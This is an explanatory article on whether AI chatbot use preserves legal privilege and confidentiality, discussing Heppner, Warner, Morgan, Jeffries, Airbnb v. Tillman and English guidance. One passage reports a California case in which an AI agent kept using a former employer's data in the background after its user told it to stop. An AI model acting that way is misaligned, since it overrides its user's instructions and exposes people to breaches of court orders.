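The English entries apply the guidance on scribes to a chatbot that edits a finished letter. The tasks are similar, since a scribe can also draft letters to other doctors, but a hospital might reasonably set different rules for each. A patient who agreed to a letter to the family doctor may not have agreed to the same account being sent to a technology company.

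In all three countries, the psychiatrist can reduce the risk by replacing the name with "the patient", leaving out the town and dates, and restoring these details after the chatbot has finished. Leaving them out makes very little difference when the task is to improve the prose.

The sister whose drinking the letter mentions is not the psychiatrist's patient, and nobody has asked her about the letter. NHS England tells clinicians to consider whether information about another person belongs in the record, and to remove it if not. In Germany the drinking may count as the sister's own secret, and it is doubtful whether the patient could consent to its disclosure on the sister's behalf. The family doctor may still need to know about it, for example if the patient is going to live with the sister. In that case the psychiatrist can add the sentence about her drinking by hand.

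## Does using a chatbot destroy legal privilege?

Using a chatbot does not automatically destroy attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, but an opponent can still ask a judge for the prompts, even if the lawyer followed every bar rule on AI. The American rulings of 2026 mostly concern people who used a chatbot without a lawyer's guidance. If a client does that on a consumer account, the conversation may never have been privileged.

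### Heppner's conversations with Claude

Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He then used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested this. That November, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, and prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside until a judge ruled on the claim.

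Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). He found that the documents lacked at least two, if not all three, of the elements of attorney-client privilege: a communication between client and lawyer, confidentiality, and the purpose of legal advice.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone was enough to reject the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody, but Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not create a privilege either.

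He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose them to outsiders, including regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. The FBI found the documents in Heppner's home, so Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed anything in this case, and the finding depended on what the company was allowed to do with the text.

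Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice. Relying on that reply is the weakest part of the opinion, since a disclaimer is weak evidence of what the user hoped to get.

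Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged. The main holding is therefore that the documents were never privileged, so Heppner had no privilege to waive.

Rakoff discusses waiver only in a footnote. Heppner's lawyers had suggested in passing that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff wrote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

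For lawyers, the footnote matters more than the main holding because their files contain so much material that was already privileged. Suppose the manufacturer's managing director receives an email from the company's lawyer explaining why $400,000 would be a good settlement, and pastes it into a personal chatbot account to ask what it means. On Rakoff's reasoning, the supplier could argue that the manufacturer has waived privilege in that advice.

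Rakoff also refused work-product protection. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it covers documents that a lawyer or the lawyer's agent prepared, or that would reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner's lawyers conceded that his reports affected their strategy but did not reflect it at the time he wrote them.

A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and that he reportedly plans to appeal. Federal defendants normally cannot appeal until they are sentenced, so a higher court may not consider the privilege ruling for some time, if the appeal raises it at all.

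In June, another defendant asked a judge in Rakoff's court to quash a government subpoena to OpenAI, arguing that the results would reveal privileged communications with his lawyer (Inner City Press, 2026).

### If a lawyer had told him to use it

Rakoff left open whether privilege could apply when a client uses a chatbot on their lawyer's instructions. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, he wrote, the chatbot "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent.

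He was referring to the Kovel doctrine, named after a 1961 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Louis Kovel was an accountant at a tax law firm. The court held that what a client told him could be privileged if it helped the lawyer advise the client. It compared him to an interpreter between a lawyer and a client who speak different languages. The privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's own advice instead of the lawyer's.

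The manufacturer's lawyer might ask the managing director to have a chatbot turn two years of delivery records into a timeline that the lawyer needs to assess the claim. The chatbot's role is then close to an interpreter's. If the director asks the chatbot whether to accept $400,000, the advice comes from the chatbot, and the exchange may not be privileged even if the lawyer told the director to ask.

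A lawyer's instruction to use a chatbot would not fix the confidentiality problem either. Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy did not depend on whether a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, so it would also apply to a client who followed a lawyer's instructions on a consumer account. A lawyer who wants to rely on Kovel should give the client access to a tool covered by a business contract and put the instruction in writing before the client starts.

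Even when counsel directs the use of a chatbot, it is uncertain whether privilege applies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, lists this among the questions *Heppner* left open. The others are whether a lawyer's own use of AI would be protected, whether a non-public tool would change the analysis, and whether another provider's privacy policy would.

### Three courts that protected the chats

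On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over her AI records. Warner was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination. Her lawyers had withdrawn, and she was using ChatGPT to help with drafting. Gilbarco had asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes her objection that the company "cannot discover what I think".

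In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026), the judge agreed with Warner that her material was protected. The federal rule for civil cases covers documents that "another party or its representative" prepares for litigation, so her material qualified even though no lawyer had worked on it. Using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because work product loses it only when someone discloses the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere in the background.

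Warner would probably have won without any of this, because Gilbarco had filed its request after the deadline for gathering evidence and Patti considered the material marginally relevant at best. He also refused Warner's request for two of the company's internal investigation reports, and said he would protect both sides' thinking.

In June, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court reached a similar result in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that Dorfman read the plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations in private and held that a non-lawyer's chats in preparation for litigation can be work product. He followed *Warner* and *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado ruling that had agreed with *Warner* on this point. But he ordered the plaintiff to hand over some pages that were not work product, and to disclose which evidence from the case it had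 given to ChatGPT.

The plaintiff in *Tate* was a company, and American courts generally require companies to appear through a lawyer. The ruling therefore probably protected a party with a lawyer, which makes it more useful than *Warner* to someone in Heppner's position.

One day later, Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Nassau County Supreme Court, a trial court in New York State, blocked a subpoena served on OpenAI in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026). A lending company and others were suing the company's former president, John Recchio, over a competing business, and sought the prompts, uploads and answers he had used in the case. They wanted to test the "basis, accuracy and authenticity" of his claims, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Recchio, who was representing himself, called this a fishing expedition.

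Fischer quashed the subpoena, holding that the chats were work product. New England Biz Law Update (2026) reports that she also found that people who use Claude or ChatGPT can reasonably expect privacy and confidentiality. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Did the user's side have a lawyer? | How the opponent sought the chats | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
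| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant | Yes, but the lawyers gave no instruction | Search warrant | No privilege or work product |
| *Warner* | Civil plaintiff | No | Request to the plaintiff | Work product |
| *Tate* | A non-lawyer on the plaintiff's side | Probably | Request to the plaintiff | Work product, except some pages |
| *Assini* | Civil defendant | No | Subpoena to OpenAI | Work product |

### How much the courts disagree

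*Warner*, *Tate* and *Assini* were all decided on work product rather than attorney-client privilege, so they are compatible with most of what Rakoff decided. Privilege is easier to waive than work product protection, so if the managing director pastes the lawyer's advice and some notes for the trial into a single prompt, the advice might lose its privilege while the notes remain work product.

Rakoff found that Heppner's documents were never work product, and his footnote on waiver concerns only privileged information. Some accounts therefore exaggerate the conflict between *Heppner* and *Tate*. Foley & Lardner, for example, describes *Tate* as rejecting *Heppner*'s view that sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection, but Rakoff did not hold this.

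Courts disagree about whether a client who has a lawyer can create work product alone. Judge Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in his district that protected a litigant's material without requiring that a lawyer direct the work. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his work-product ruling surprising and describes the civil rule's reference to documents prepared by a party as "about as clear as a rule can be".

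Fischer distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case, which explains part of the difference. The federal criminal rules also protect documents that a defendant makes while preparing a defence, but only when prosecutors ask for them in the pretrial exchange of evidence. In *Heppner* the FBI had used a search warrant, so Rakoff found that the rule did not apply. But he also rejected the reasoning in *Shih*, a civil case, which suggests that he would read work product just as narrowly in a civil lawsuit, although the wording of the civil rule weighs against that reading.

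*Warner* and *Assini* are not very good tests of the disagreement, because the litigants had no lawyers and had to do the legal work themselves. Above the Law, a legal news site, suggests that the court might have decided *Warner* differently if the litigant had had a lawyer and used ChatGPT without the lawyer's knowledge. *Tate* is better evidence that some judges would protect such a client.

The rulings also appear to conflict over whether a chatbot is an outsider or merely a tool. JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* argues that Rakoff treated it as an outsider and Patti treated it as a tool, and that only one can be right. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper criticise *Heppner* in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*, and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* replies to their article.

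This argument matters less than it seems. Patti did not need to call ChatGPT a tool, because OpenAI was not Warner's adversary and sharing her text with it could not easily waive work-product protection. Rakoff relied on the policy of Anthropic, which is an outsider whether or not Claude is a tool. Whether the text stays confidential should depend on the terms on which the company receives it. Fischer's view of users' expectations under such terms is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's.

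### Should a privacy policy decide?

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped once he established that Claude was not Heppner's lawyer. If Heppner had searched Google for defence strategies or discussed them with a knowledgeable friend, he would have had no privilege either.

They object to the reasoning about confidentiality. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology products have similar privacy terms, they write, so the same reasoning could remove privilege from any document a client writes or stores online. Courts have often looked instead at what users reasonably expect. New Jersey's highest court held that an employee who read personal email on a work computer had not waived privilege, despite the employer's policy of monitoring internet use. In 2024, the federal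 appeals court in New York held that Google's terms did not remove a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his email as against the government.

The comparison with email is less convincing for a consumer chatbot whose provider trains on conversations or pays contractors to read and rate them, because people do not expect an email provider to do that with their messages. The 2024 case also concerned limits on government searches, which protect much material that is not privileged. But Rakoff's own authority has a similar weakness. He cited Judge Stein's decision in the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI for the idea that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose. Stein was considering de-identified logs under a protective order, whereas the conversations the FBI found were not anonymous.

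Curl and Kshirsagar would ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This test is fairer to people who never read privacy policies. But it is harder to apply in advance, because a lawyer who can check the contract before uploading a memo still has to guess what a judge will later think reasonable.

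They also say that whether a model memorising a document counts as disclosure for privilege purposes is an open question. Courts will seldom need to answer it, because by the time a model trains on the settlement memo, the lawyer has already sent the text to the provider, and any waiver happened then. The question would matter if an enterprise provider promised not to train on the memo, did so by mistake, and the model's output later revealed the $400,000 to the supplier. The manufacturer could then reasonably argue that it had chosen to disclose the memo only to a company bound to keep it confidential.

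### The English tribunal and "open source" tools

English lawyers have to take account of the Upper Tribunal's remark, in the case usually called *Munir*, that putting client documents into ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The issue arose almost by accident, after the tribunal summoned the adviser, Tahir Mohammed, to explain a fictitious case in his grounds of appeal. He volunteered what he had put into ChatGPT and said he now realised this was a data breach.

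So nobody argued that the documents had stayed confidential. Fields points out that the tribunal also heard no evidence about how the technology works, and that the High Court is free to disagree with the tribunal. The tribunal introduced its warning with "We also observe" in the body of the decision, but repeated it without those words in the general conclusions and in the summary at the top, where it reads like a ruling. Fields reports that guidance from the barristers' regulator and material from the Law Society have since cited it.

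Some of the documents were probably never privileged. The Home Office had written the decision letters, so Mohammed's clients could hardly have claimed privilege to withhold them from the Home Office, although he still had to keep the letters confidential. His draft emails explaining the decisions to clients have a much stronger claim to privilege.

The Law Gazette explains that "open source" properly describes software whose code anyone may inspect, modify and reuse. A firm can run an open-source model on a computer in its own office without sending anything to anyone else. Read literally, the tribunal's warning would apply to that arrangement, which is among the safest available.

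The tribunal named Microsoft Copilot as a "closed source" tool without these risks. Fields replies that Copilot also processes documents on servers outside the firm, and that it is Microsoft's contract that protects them. Goodwin's *Proceed with Caution* (2026) notes that many providers sell public and enterprise versions of the same tool on very different terms, so a product's name is not a reliable guide to the protection it offers.

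Fields also rejects the common defence that uploading a document converts it into lists of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers have recovered names, dates and financial details from such lists. A simpler objection is that chatbot providers commonly store the readable text as well.

He proposes that lawyers check whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the material and, if it does, keep confidential documents out of its tool. This test is easy to apply and rules out most consumer accounts. Applied strictly, it would also rule out some enterprise tools, because their providers may let staff examine text that safety software has flagged. A contract that allows such review only in rare cases, by people bound to secrecy, seems compatible with confidentiality.

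English law gives some support to this more relaxed view. Its courts accept that someone can show a privileged document to a particular outsider in confidence and keep the privilege against everyone else. ChatGPT does not place documents in the public domain, so this principle could still apply. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had received the document in confidence, and under consumer terms it could easily find that OpenAI had not.

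In England, without prejudice privilege separately protects settlement talks, generally keeping the parties' offers to each other out of evidence. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* argues that using AI is less likely to waive this privilege, because it does not depend on confidentiality. That would help with an offer the manufacturer had already made to the supplier, but not with the lowest figure it would accept, which it had told only its lawyer.

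Local Government Lawyer's *Chancellor warns AI use could put legal professional privilege at risk* reports on an April 2026 speech by Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court and one of England's most senior judges. He said that AI does not change the legal test for privilege, but that its growing use puts privilege at real risk unless lawyers safeguard confidentiality. A speech does not bind other judges, and no English court has yet ruled on the question after hearing argument.

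### A lawyer with an enterprise tool

None of these decisions settles what happens when a lawyer puts a client's document into a tool with a proper business contract. The National Law Review says the most important case is a closely related one, in which a client uses enterprise AI at the lawyer's direction, and that it is still unresolved.

In the United States, the manufacturer's lawyer would have a strong claim to work-product protection for the settlement memo and the prompt around it. The lawyer wrote both for a lawsuit, so both texts meet even Rakoff's narrow definition, and an AI provider is not the supplier's ally. The claim might hold even if the lawyer used a consumer account, although doing so could still breach the duty of confidentiality.

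The privilege in what the client told the lawyer is easier to lose. If the lawyer used a consumer account, the supplier can cite Rakoff's footnote and argue that the lawyer waived the privilege on the client's behalf, which most American courts think a lawyer can do. An enterprise contract removes most of the basis for this argument because it limits what the provider may do with the text. The provider may still have to obey a court order, but so may companies that store law firms' files, and lawyers have used such companies for years without losing privilege.

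The contract matters even more when no dispute is expected. A lawyer advising the manufacturer on a new supply agreement is not preparing for litigation, so work-product protection does not apply and attorney-client privilege is the only protection. Curl and Kshirsagar observe that people consult lawyers about much more than lawsuits.

A firm should also keep a copy of the terms in force when it used the tool. Rakoff quoted an archived version of Anthropic's policy dated February 2025, a year before his ruling. If a dispute over a 2026 prompt arises in 2029, the provider's web page will by then not show what it promised in 2026.

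The firm's own contract doesn't protect advice that a client pastes into a personal chatbot account. Curl and Kshirsagar think lawyers should have a duty to advise clients on how to use these tools. The manufacturer's lawyer could do this in two sentences at the top of any sensitive email, asking the client not to put the email into a chatbot and offering to explain anything unclear.

### Should conversations with AI have their own privilege?

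Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has urged lawmakers to give conversations with AI a legal privilege. The best argument for this is that people who cannot afford human experts lose most without some protection. A client who speaks little English can hire an interpreter to talk to a lawyer and keep the privilege, but one who uses an AI translator might lose it. Curl and Kshirsagar put the price of a legal interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour and that of a forensic accountant at $300 to $500, though they do not propose a privilege for chatbots as such.

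People who cannot afford a lawyer may depend on a chatbot even more. In his speech, Birss considered whether privilege might extend to a chatbot's advice. According to Wiggin's *Privilege and AI*, he said that when litigants without lawyers use AI, they quite often present their cases more clearly than he would have expected, although the material can be long and partly wrong.

Ira Robbins argued the opposite in *Against an AI Privilege*, a November 2025 article that Rakoff quotes. Robbins holds that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". For lawyers, this means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client fiduciary duties (duties to put the client's interests first) and can be disciplined for breaking them, and a user has no such relationship with Claude.

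Not every privilege depends on a licence, since American law also protects what spouses tell each other in confidence. But Robbins' point about duties is strong. Privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court, and in return a lawyer must refuse to help a client lie to the court and must answer to a professional body. Chatbot providers accept no comparable obligations to their users. A law could impose some, for example by forbidding providers to train on legal conversations or let staff read them, and that would strengthen the case for a privilege.

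It is also unclear how much a privilege would change people's behaviour. The usual justification is that clients will not speak frankly to a lawyer without it, yet Heppner discussed his defence with Claude under a policy that did not promise secrecy. More rulings like the one in his case could make people warier. But a broad privilege would invite abuse, because a company could have its employees discuss awkward subjects with a chatbot and then withhold the record. Such a privilege would also have given OpenAI stronger grounds for refusing the newspapers' demand for users' chats.

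English courts are unlikely to extend privilege to legal advice from chatbots without Parliament. Spencer West's *Paste, Wait, Waive* says that anyone arguing for this extension has to address *Prudential*, a 2013 case in which the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants advising on tax law. The majority thought Parliament should decide. The case for chatbots would be harder to make, because accountants at least belong to a regulated profession.

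American courts could solve much of the problem without a new privilege, because work product protects preparation for a lawsuit and does not depend on a professional relationship. Courts could follow the wording of the civil rule and protect what clients prepare for their own cases, whether or not they have a lawyer. Legislators could extend the same protection to documents seized in a criminal search. These changes would have covered Heppner's reports, but they would not help a tenant who asks a chatbot to explain a lease before any dispute has arisen and whose landlord demands the conversation two years later.

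## What safeguards have courts imposed on confidential evidence?

Each side in an American lawsuit can withhold privileged documents but must hand over most other relevant ones, however private. The manufacturer would have to give the supplier its accounts and customer contracts. If the psychiatrist's patient sued someone over a psychiatric injury, the defendant's lawyers could well obtain the discharge letter. Those lawyers owe a duty of confidentiality to their own client, not to the patient, so the patient depends on a protective order to keep the letter confidential. In 2025 and 2026, American judges began to specify in these orders the safeguards an AI tool must have before a party may enter the other side's confidential material into it.

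Under a typical protective order, each side marks its sensitive documents as confidential. The other side may use them only for the lawsuit, may show them only to listed people such as lawyers and experts, and must return or destroy them when the case ends. The U.S. District Court's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders for the District of Kansas* point out that a court cannot make outsiders obey such an order unless they agree to it. An AI provider is normally an outsider, so judges control it indirectly by telling the parties which tools they may use.

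Bloomberg Government's *Attorney in Uber Assault Cases Fined $30,000 for Data Misuse* (2026) reports that a court fined a lawyer $30,000 for using Uber's confidential documents from one lawsuit in another. Uber had asked for $168,573 but had not shown that the disclosure caused, or would probably cause, significant harm. The case did not concern AI, but if other courts take the same approach, a party whose evidence goes into a chatbot may recover little, because it will rarely be able to show what happened to the text afterwards.

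### The conditions in *Morgan v. V2X*

Archie Morgan sued his former employer, V2X, for discrimination and represented himself. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using and asked the court to restrict the use of AI on its confidential documents. Morgan objected that this would deny him modern tools while V2X's lawyers kept their own.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado first held that work-product protection can cover a self-represented litigant's use of AI. Like the judge in *Warner*, she relied on the wording of the federal civil rule, which its drafters changed in 1970 to cover more than lawyers' work. She distinguished *Heppner* partly because Morgan was his own advocate, so he could not have acted apart from his lawyer.

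Morgan also kept the protection even though a company stored his text. Braswell compared chatbots with email, as Curl and Kshirsagar do, and noted that chatbots encourage users to confide in them. The provider was also very unlikely to give his text to V2X unless legally compelled to.

Morgan still had to name the tool, and Braswell gave him ten days to do so. Morgan argued that his choice of software would reveal his strategy, but he did not explain how. He also seemed to have already put V2X's confidential documents into an AI system, and V2X could not assess the damage without knowing which one. The Texas judge in *Tate* also wanted to know what had gone into ChatGPT, but left open whether putting it there had breached the protective order, according to Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026).

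Both sides in *Morgan* proposed wording for the new restriction. Morgan would have allowed any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms did not let the provider train on the documents or have people review them. Braswell thought this dealt mainly with hackers and was too vague about the provider's own use of the data. She preferred V2X's version but found it over-engineered to fit the contracts V2X already had with AI companies. She wrote her own clause, under which nobody may enter confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

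- forbids the provider to store or use the information to train or improve its model
- forbids disclosure to third parties, except those essential to running the service, who must accept equally protective obligations
- lets the user delete all the confidential information on request.

The user must also keep written documentation of these terms.

Lawyers may disagree about whether the clause allows storage. Baker Botts' *AI On Trial* (2026) reads it as requiring a guarantee against retention. The more natural reading is that the clause forbids only storage for training, since a right to delete would be pointless if the provider stored nothing. A provider could then keep a 30-day safety log.

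In one respect, the clause protects V2X less than Morgan's proposal, which would have excluded providers whose terms allow human review. Braswell restricted only disclosure to third parties, and a provider's employees are not third parties. Her clause also makes no exception for legal demands. No provider can promise to disobey a court order, so a literal reading would exclude every hosted tool. Braswell cannot have meant that, because she expected some enterprise accounts to qualify.

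### "Open-loop" tools in *Jeffries v. Harcros*

*Jeffries* concerns people who live within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City and say its emissions made them ill. The protective order already restricted AI use on confidential documents. The companies that had owned the plant wanted the same restrictions on every document produced in the case, including those not marked confidential. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed on 25 March 2026, five days before the ruling in *Morgan*.

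In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas treats "open loop" as another word for "public" and describes an open tool as one that continually improves itself with the data people submit. A closed tool is in effect one that meets the order's conditions, which include a secure environment and a ban on training any tool that isn't used only for this case. Smith (2026), writing for the legal software company Everlaw in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Bar on Open-Loop AI Tools*, adds that contracts for closed tools forbid the provider to train its public models on the data.

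These definitions don't settle how to classify a personal ChatGPT account with training switched off. The provider does not use the documents to improve its models, but the account is public in that anyone can open one, and it has no negotiated contract. A cautious party would treat it as open. The description of open tools also repeats the mistaken idea that chatbots learn from each prompt as it arrives.

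Mitchell gave several reasons for the wider ban. Someone who hands over a privileged document by mistake can often demand it back, but retrieving it becomes practically impossible after a model has trained on it. The plant belongs to an industry that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, so criminals might exploit its documents. Two of the companies are subject to the GDPR, and their employees had not consented to this use of their data. Finally, a company might hand over less and black out more if it feared that everything it produced might end up in a public AI tool.

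The residents' lawyers objected that they were free to post the unmarked documents on a website, so putting them into a chatbot could hardly do more harm. Mitchell replied that public AI tools create a "centralized repository" that makes information available on a new scale. That is not a good answer, because the public cannot search a provider's servers, whereas anyone, including companies collecting training data, can read a public website.

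Her concern about mistakes is more persuasive. Few lawyers would post thousands of unread documents online, but they might well upload them to an AI tool to avoid reading them, and the documents could include privileged ones sent by accident. The argument about consent is too broad. The GDPR allows several grounds for using personal data besides consent, and if consent were essential, closed tools would need it too.

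Mitchell had little evidence on which to decide. The companies offered no statement from a security expert, and the residents' lawyers never directly answered the claim that deletion was impossible. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order’s AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, think the ruling's broader message applies to all cases. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, warns that a party who demands the same ban in a routine contract dispute may look obstructive. Bush's view is closer to the ruling, because Mitchell relied on the risks "in this particular case". The manufacturer's claim over late deliveries is a routine contract dispute, so the supplier would probably need a special reason to get such a ban.

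### Files that an AI agent can open

At the end of 2025, the Kansas federal court also added an optional AI clause to the form order it offers lawyers. Under the clause, a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that it can delete the information when the case ends, that no unauthorised person can access the information or the tool's answers, and that the environment is secure. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, the parties adopted the clause with a stricter procedure, which required anyone intending to submit such information to first certify each safeguard in writing to the other side, according to Robinson (2026) in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*.

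Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against Airbnb's trademark claim, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive, including marketing data and settlement agreements. He let Codex, an OpenAI program that can carry out tasks on a user's computer, open them when it worked on the case. He did not certify anything first. When Airbnb's lawyers questioned him under oath in July 2026, he said that "nothing has been uploaded" but acknowledged that AI had examined an expert's report.

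On 2 December Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. This fits how Codex works, because its model runs on OpenAI's servers. When Codex reads a file on the user's computer, it sends text from the file to OpenAI, much as if the user had pasted it into a chatbot.

Wieland's reasoning seems to cover even files that Codex could have opened but never did, although she also noted that it had reviewed some. A rule based on access is easier to enforce, because the other side can't see which files an agent opened. Under such a rule, a lawyer who gives an agent access to a folder should assume that everything in it counts as submitted.

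Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files where his AI tools could not reach them, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had drafted with it. Either side could still object to the district judge. Her order is one answer to what happens when someone breaches an AI clause, which the Bloomberg Government commentary *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) had called an open question in June.

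Moving confidential files out of an AI agent's reach is safer than telling the agent not to use them. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a California case in which a restraining order barred Benjamin Brown from using his former employer's data or any AI agent built with it. Brown said he had told his agent to stop and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept using the data in the background. The court treated this as Brown's own violation.

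### What Tillman could not certify

The clause required Tillman to certify that he could delete all the confidential information from the tool. He told Airbnb that he could erase his case folder and the program's saved answers, but that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems".

Almost any customer of a hosted AI service would have the same problem. A large law firm may have a stronger contract than the one covering Tillman's business-level ChatGPT account, but it usually can't inspect the provider's backups either. A court order can also prevent a provider from keeping its promise to delete data, as the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI showed.

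Braswell's clause avoids the problem because it requires a contractual right to delete, which a user can check by reading the contract. This gives the owner of the documents a weaker assurance, but one the receiving party can give honestly. Under the *Airbnb* wording, a careful receiving party could attach the provider's terms to the certificate, list every exception, and ask the owner to accept them before uploading any file. If the owner refuses, the receiving party can ask the judge to change the clause.

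### Which conditions can a small practice meet?

| | *Morgan* | *Jeffries* | *Airbnb* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents covered | Confidential | All produced in the case | Confidential |
| Training | The contract must forbid it | Only a tool used exclusively for the case | Not mentioned |
| Storage during the case | Probably allowed, but not for training | Allowed in a secure environment | Allowed in a secure environment |
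| Deletion | On request, under the contract | When the case ends | When the case ends |
| Access | No third parties, except those the service needs | Secure environment; nobody unauthorised may reach trained-in data | Nobody unauthorised |
| Proof | Keep the contract terms on file | Notify the other side, which may object | Certify each safeguard in writing first |

A small practice can handle the notices and record-keeping itself, and it can buy a business product that does not train on its documents by default. Under *Morgan* it should check that the contract forbids training, because a default setting can be changed. Training would probably also make the deletion condition in the *Airbnb* clause impossible to meet, although the clause does not mention training.

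The *Airbnb* condition on access may be the hardest to meet. The Kansas form's suggested list of authorised people includes companies hired for litigation services specifically in connection with the case, which doesn't describe an ordinary AI subscription well. If the provider's safety staff can open a flagged conversation, a lawyer can't truthfully promise that nobody unauthorised has access. Only the provider can remove that access, and a small customer has little power to make it do so.

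Some other courts have set conditions that are simpler but harder to satisfy. Bush quotes two criminal cases in Washington State in which the court barred any AI tool that left rights to the data with anyone who had not explicitly agreed to be covered by the order. Bush expects most commercial providers to refuse. In *Fiorito*, a Minnesota court banned uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform. Favro's *A New eDiscovery Frontier* reports that the protective order in *Warner* did the same. A complete ban is easy to follow, but it also rules out secure tools.

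A model on the firm's own computer would avoid most dependence on a provider, but several of these clauses fit it badly. *Fiorito* might ban it if read literally, and *Morgan* requires a contract with an AI provider even though the provider would never receive the documents. A looser clause on the website of the law firm Nelson Mullins expressly allows self-hosted models and requires only a good-faith basis for believing that the contract forbids general training. Judges could add the same permission for self-hosted models in a sentence.

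### People without lawyers

Braswell acknowledged that her clause would bar most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools from handling confidential documents, and that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Suitable accounts might be available only to organisations, or cost more than such a person could afford. She therefore cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential, and noted that Morgan could still use AI for work that did not involve confidential documents.

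In *Jeffries*, where the residents had lawyers, Mitchell was less sympathetic to complaints about cost. She noted that the residents had not quantified the extra expense and that the restriction applied equally to both sides. But complying with it costs much less for a company that already has an enterprise contract than for someone who would have to buy one for a single case.

Some people without a lawyer can still comply with the clauses. Tillman had a business-level account, and according to Robinson he broke the order by failing to certify the safeguards, not by choosing an unsafe product. Someone with technical skill could also run a model at home if the order allowed it. Most people, though, could use a model only for legal research and drafting. They would have to read the other side's confidential documents unaided, perhaps thousands of pages, while the company's lawyers had software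 to do it. A judge could reduce this gap by making the party that wants the restriction pay for a tool that satisfies it, but neither Braswell nor Mitchell did so.

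## Which technical safeguards work, and what do they leave exposed?

A contract or protective order can forbid a provider to train on client documents, but the client usually cannot verify that the provider complied. Technical safeguards can prevent leaks even when someone breaks these rules, but each covers only some kinds of leak, and several offer no protection against a subpoena or misconfigured access permissions.

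The simplest safeguard is not to train on client files, because a model cannot memorise a memo it never trained on. The firm gives up the benefit of that training, which was about six percentage points of diagnostic accuracy in the Yale hospital study. Retrieval can recover some of that benefit by putting relevant documents into the prompt, but the text still passes through the provider's servers, and a tool with the wrong permissions can fetch it for the wrong lawyer.

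### Removing names and other details

Removing identifiers before a document leaves the organisation helps against every route of disclosure, because whoever obtains the text learns less from it. It is also cheap. However, people can recognise a patient from very few details.

Suppose the psychiatrist's hospital discharges 2,000 psychiatric patients a year, and one in 200 has the diagnosis given in the discharge letter. Once the name is removed, about ten patients a year match the letter. If the letter also gives the exact date of discharge, the patient is almost certainly the only match. Keeping only the year, as the US safe-harbor list requires, brings the number back to about ten. But the letter also describes a suicide attempt and a sister who drinks, and a former spouse would need only one of those facts to identify the patient among the ten.

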